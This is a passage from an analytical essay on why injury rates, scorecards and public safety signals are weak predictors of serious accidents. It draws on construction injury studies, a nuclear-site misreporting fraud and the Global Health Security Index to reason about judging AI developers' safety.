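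Airlines have the same problem despite flying millions of passengers. In *Airlines as baseball players*, Czerwinski and Barnett (2006) report that differences in passengers' death risk between airlines in rich countries are almost never statistically significant. They add that fatal crashes are so rare that even a lopsided split of crashes between airlines would probably not reach significance, so the lack of a proven difference doesn't show that these airlines are equally safe.

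Even ratings based on plentiful data can be unstable. *The problem with composite indicators* cites simulations in which about 30 per cent of American hospitals would change their official star rating from one year to the next by chance alone. Hospitals treat thousands of patients a year, whereas an AI developer may release only a few major models in that time.

### How random are injury rates?

Many companies judge safety by the recordable injury rate (TRIR), which looked so good at Texas City. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues took monthly injury records from ten construction companies, fitted a statistical model to each company's past rates, and tested how well it predicted later ones. They concluded that 96 to 98 per cent of the variation was random, and that a company needs at least 100 months of data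 before its past rate predicts its future rate reasonably well.

Hallowell and colleagues illustrate this with two invented companies. One has seven injuries in 980,000 working hours, a rate of 1.4, and the other has 24 injuries in six million hours, a rate of 0.8. These records aren't enough to tell which company is safer, even though the first company's rate is nearly twice the second's, because the range of plausible true rates is 0.69 to 2.95 for the first and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. To estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need data from about 300 million working hours, or roughly 150,000 full-time employees for a year.

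The study of ten construction companies also found no association between injury rates and deaths. Ten companies could easily be too few to reveal a link as weak as the one in the study of American mines, so the two results may not conflict. Both suggest that a single company's injury rate is very weak evidence of its chance of a fatal accident.

Counts of rarer events are noisier still, relative to their size. If accidents happen independently, the typical random swing in a yearly count is about the square root of the expected number. A company that expects 100 injuries a year will often have ten more or fewer, a swing of 10 per cent, while one that expects four will often have two more or fewer, a swing of 50 per cent.

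A record free of major accidents is therefore weak reassurance. If one developer averages a major accident every ten years and another is three times as dangerous, the safer one has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a year without an accident, and the more dangerous one has a 74 per cent chance. A clean year is thus only 1.2 times as likely for the safer developer. Ten clean years would be 7.4 times as likely, but no frontier developer's models, staff and methods will stay the same for ten years. Even at the chemical company, a much slower-moving business, survey scores predicted the more serious incidents for only about three months.

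### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator usually becomes less informative once people are rewarded for improving it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, the contractor Shaw Group earned bonuses for low injury rates while doing maintenance and construction at three nuclear sites of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government. *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, 2013) reports that Shaw's safety manager, Walter Cardin, misreported injuries between 2004 and 2006. The evidence at his trial covered more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments.

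The company collected over $2.5 million in bonuses based on the false rates and later paid back twice that amount. Cardin was sentenced to 78 months in prison. Some employees testified that he had caused their medical treatment to be denied or delayed. The prosecutor said that workers had also become more reluctant to report injuries and that employers had failed to fix hazards. The bonus scheme therefore made the indicator unreliable and the sites more dangerous.

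If some developers hide a warning sign, seeing it can become evidence against an accident. In the invented example, suppose half of the developers that are heading for an accident and show the sign learn to hide it, while safer developers have no reason to. The sign is then visible at 35 per cent of the dangerous developers and still at 40 per cent of the rest. The likelihood ratio drops from 1.75 to 0.875, so seeing the sign should lower the estimated chance of an accident from 10 per cent to about 9. A forecaster still using the old ratio would raise it to about 16.

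Some signals from AI developers are much easier to fake than others. Nobody appears to have measured how hard each one is to fake, so the order in the table, from easiest to hardest, is a judgement.

| Signal | How to improve it without becoming safer | A version that is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and statements | Write better ones | An outsider's record of exceptions |
| Size of the safety staff | Give product engineers safety titles | Staff time spent on each release test |
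| Number of safety papers | Split one study into several | Published methods found in released models |
| Benchmark scores | Train on similar questions | Tests whose questions stay private |
| Outside evaluation | Choose a narrow question | Broad access and the right to publish |
| Delaying a valuable model | Relabel a delay that was coming anyway | A delay checked against the earlier schedule |

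Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute reached a similar view of the first row. They found stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice because reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

A signal that is easy to send can still be informative when it is missing. Suppose 98 per cent of careful developers publish a safety framework and so do 90 per cent of those heading for an accident. If a developer publishes one, the forecast chance of an accident should fall only from 10 to 9 per cent, since nearly everyone does it. If it doesn't, the forecast should rise to 36 per cent. The institute advised four of its nine companies to publish a full framework. But three of those four are Chinese and may be relying on their government's rules, so a missing framework is probably weaker evidence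 than in this invented example.

### First place can still be unprepared

All these calculations assume that a signal still means what it did in the past. Fast capability growth undermines that assumption, because stronger models can cause accidents at developers whose precautions used to be sufficient.

If new models put another 200 of the 1,000 imaginary developers on course for an accident, whether or not they show the sign, 80 of them would show it, the same 40 per cent as before. There would then be 300 developers heading for an accident, 150 of them showing the sign, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.75 to 1.25.

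| | Before the stronger models | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident overall | 10% | 30% |
| If the sign is present | 16% | 35% |
| If the sign is absent | 5% | 26% |

A developer without the warning sign is now in more danger than one with it was before. Someone who kept comparing developers by this sign would still correctly judge those without it safer, but would miss that the risk had tripled. The 2026 break-ins at four AI companies, including the three with the highest safety scores, may be an early example of this.

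A ranking can hide such a change. Suppose the invented developer has finished 14 of its 20 tests and its closest rival has finished 10. The developer ranks first but is still 6 tests short. If a more capable model then needs 35 tests, the developer can finish another 10 and keep its lead, but it will be 11 tests short.

The Covid pandemic exposed the same problem in a scorecard for countries. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, though it ranked 175th for access to healthcare. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2019), a nonprofit that helped produce the index, warned at the time that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was 40.2. After Covid spread, the nonprofit explained on its *Risky Business* blog that first place did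 not mean the United States was adequately prepared.

An early check of the Global Health Security Index against Covid deaths gave the opposite result from a later one. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared 20 European countries. In mid-2020, countries with better scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of +0.52). By the end of that year there was no correlation, and by the end of 2021 countries with better scores had fewer deaths per person (−0.71).

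Part of the early result came from how well countries counted infections. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no link between the index and reported infections in the first 100 days, after allowing for national income. Once the researchers corrected for infections that countries had missed, a 10 per cent higher index score was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer infections. Counts of misconduct by AI developers' models have the same bias, because developers that monitor their models more closely record more of the misconduct that occurs.

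The index may also have measured wealth more than preparation. In Goldschmidt's data, national income per person predicted excess deaths (deaths above the normal level) about as well as the index did. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* and found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they compared countries at similar stages of economic development, and faded after 2021. A safety score for AI developers could likewise reflect how rich or well established a company is, so a fair test would compare developers with similar resources and equally capable models.
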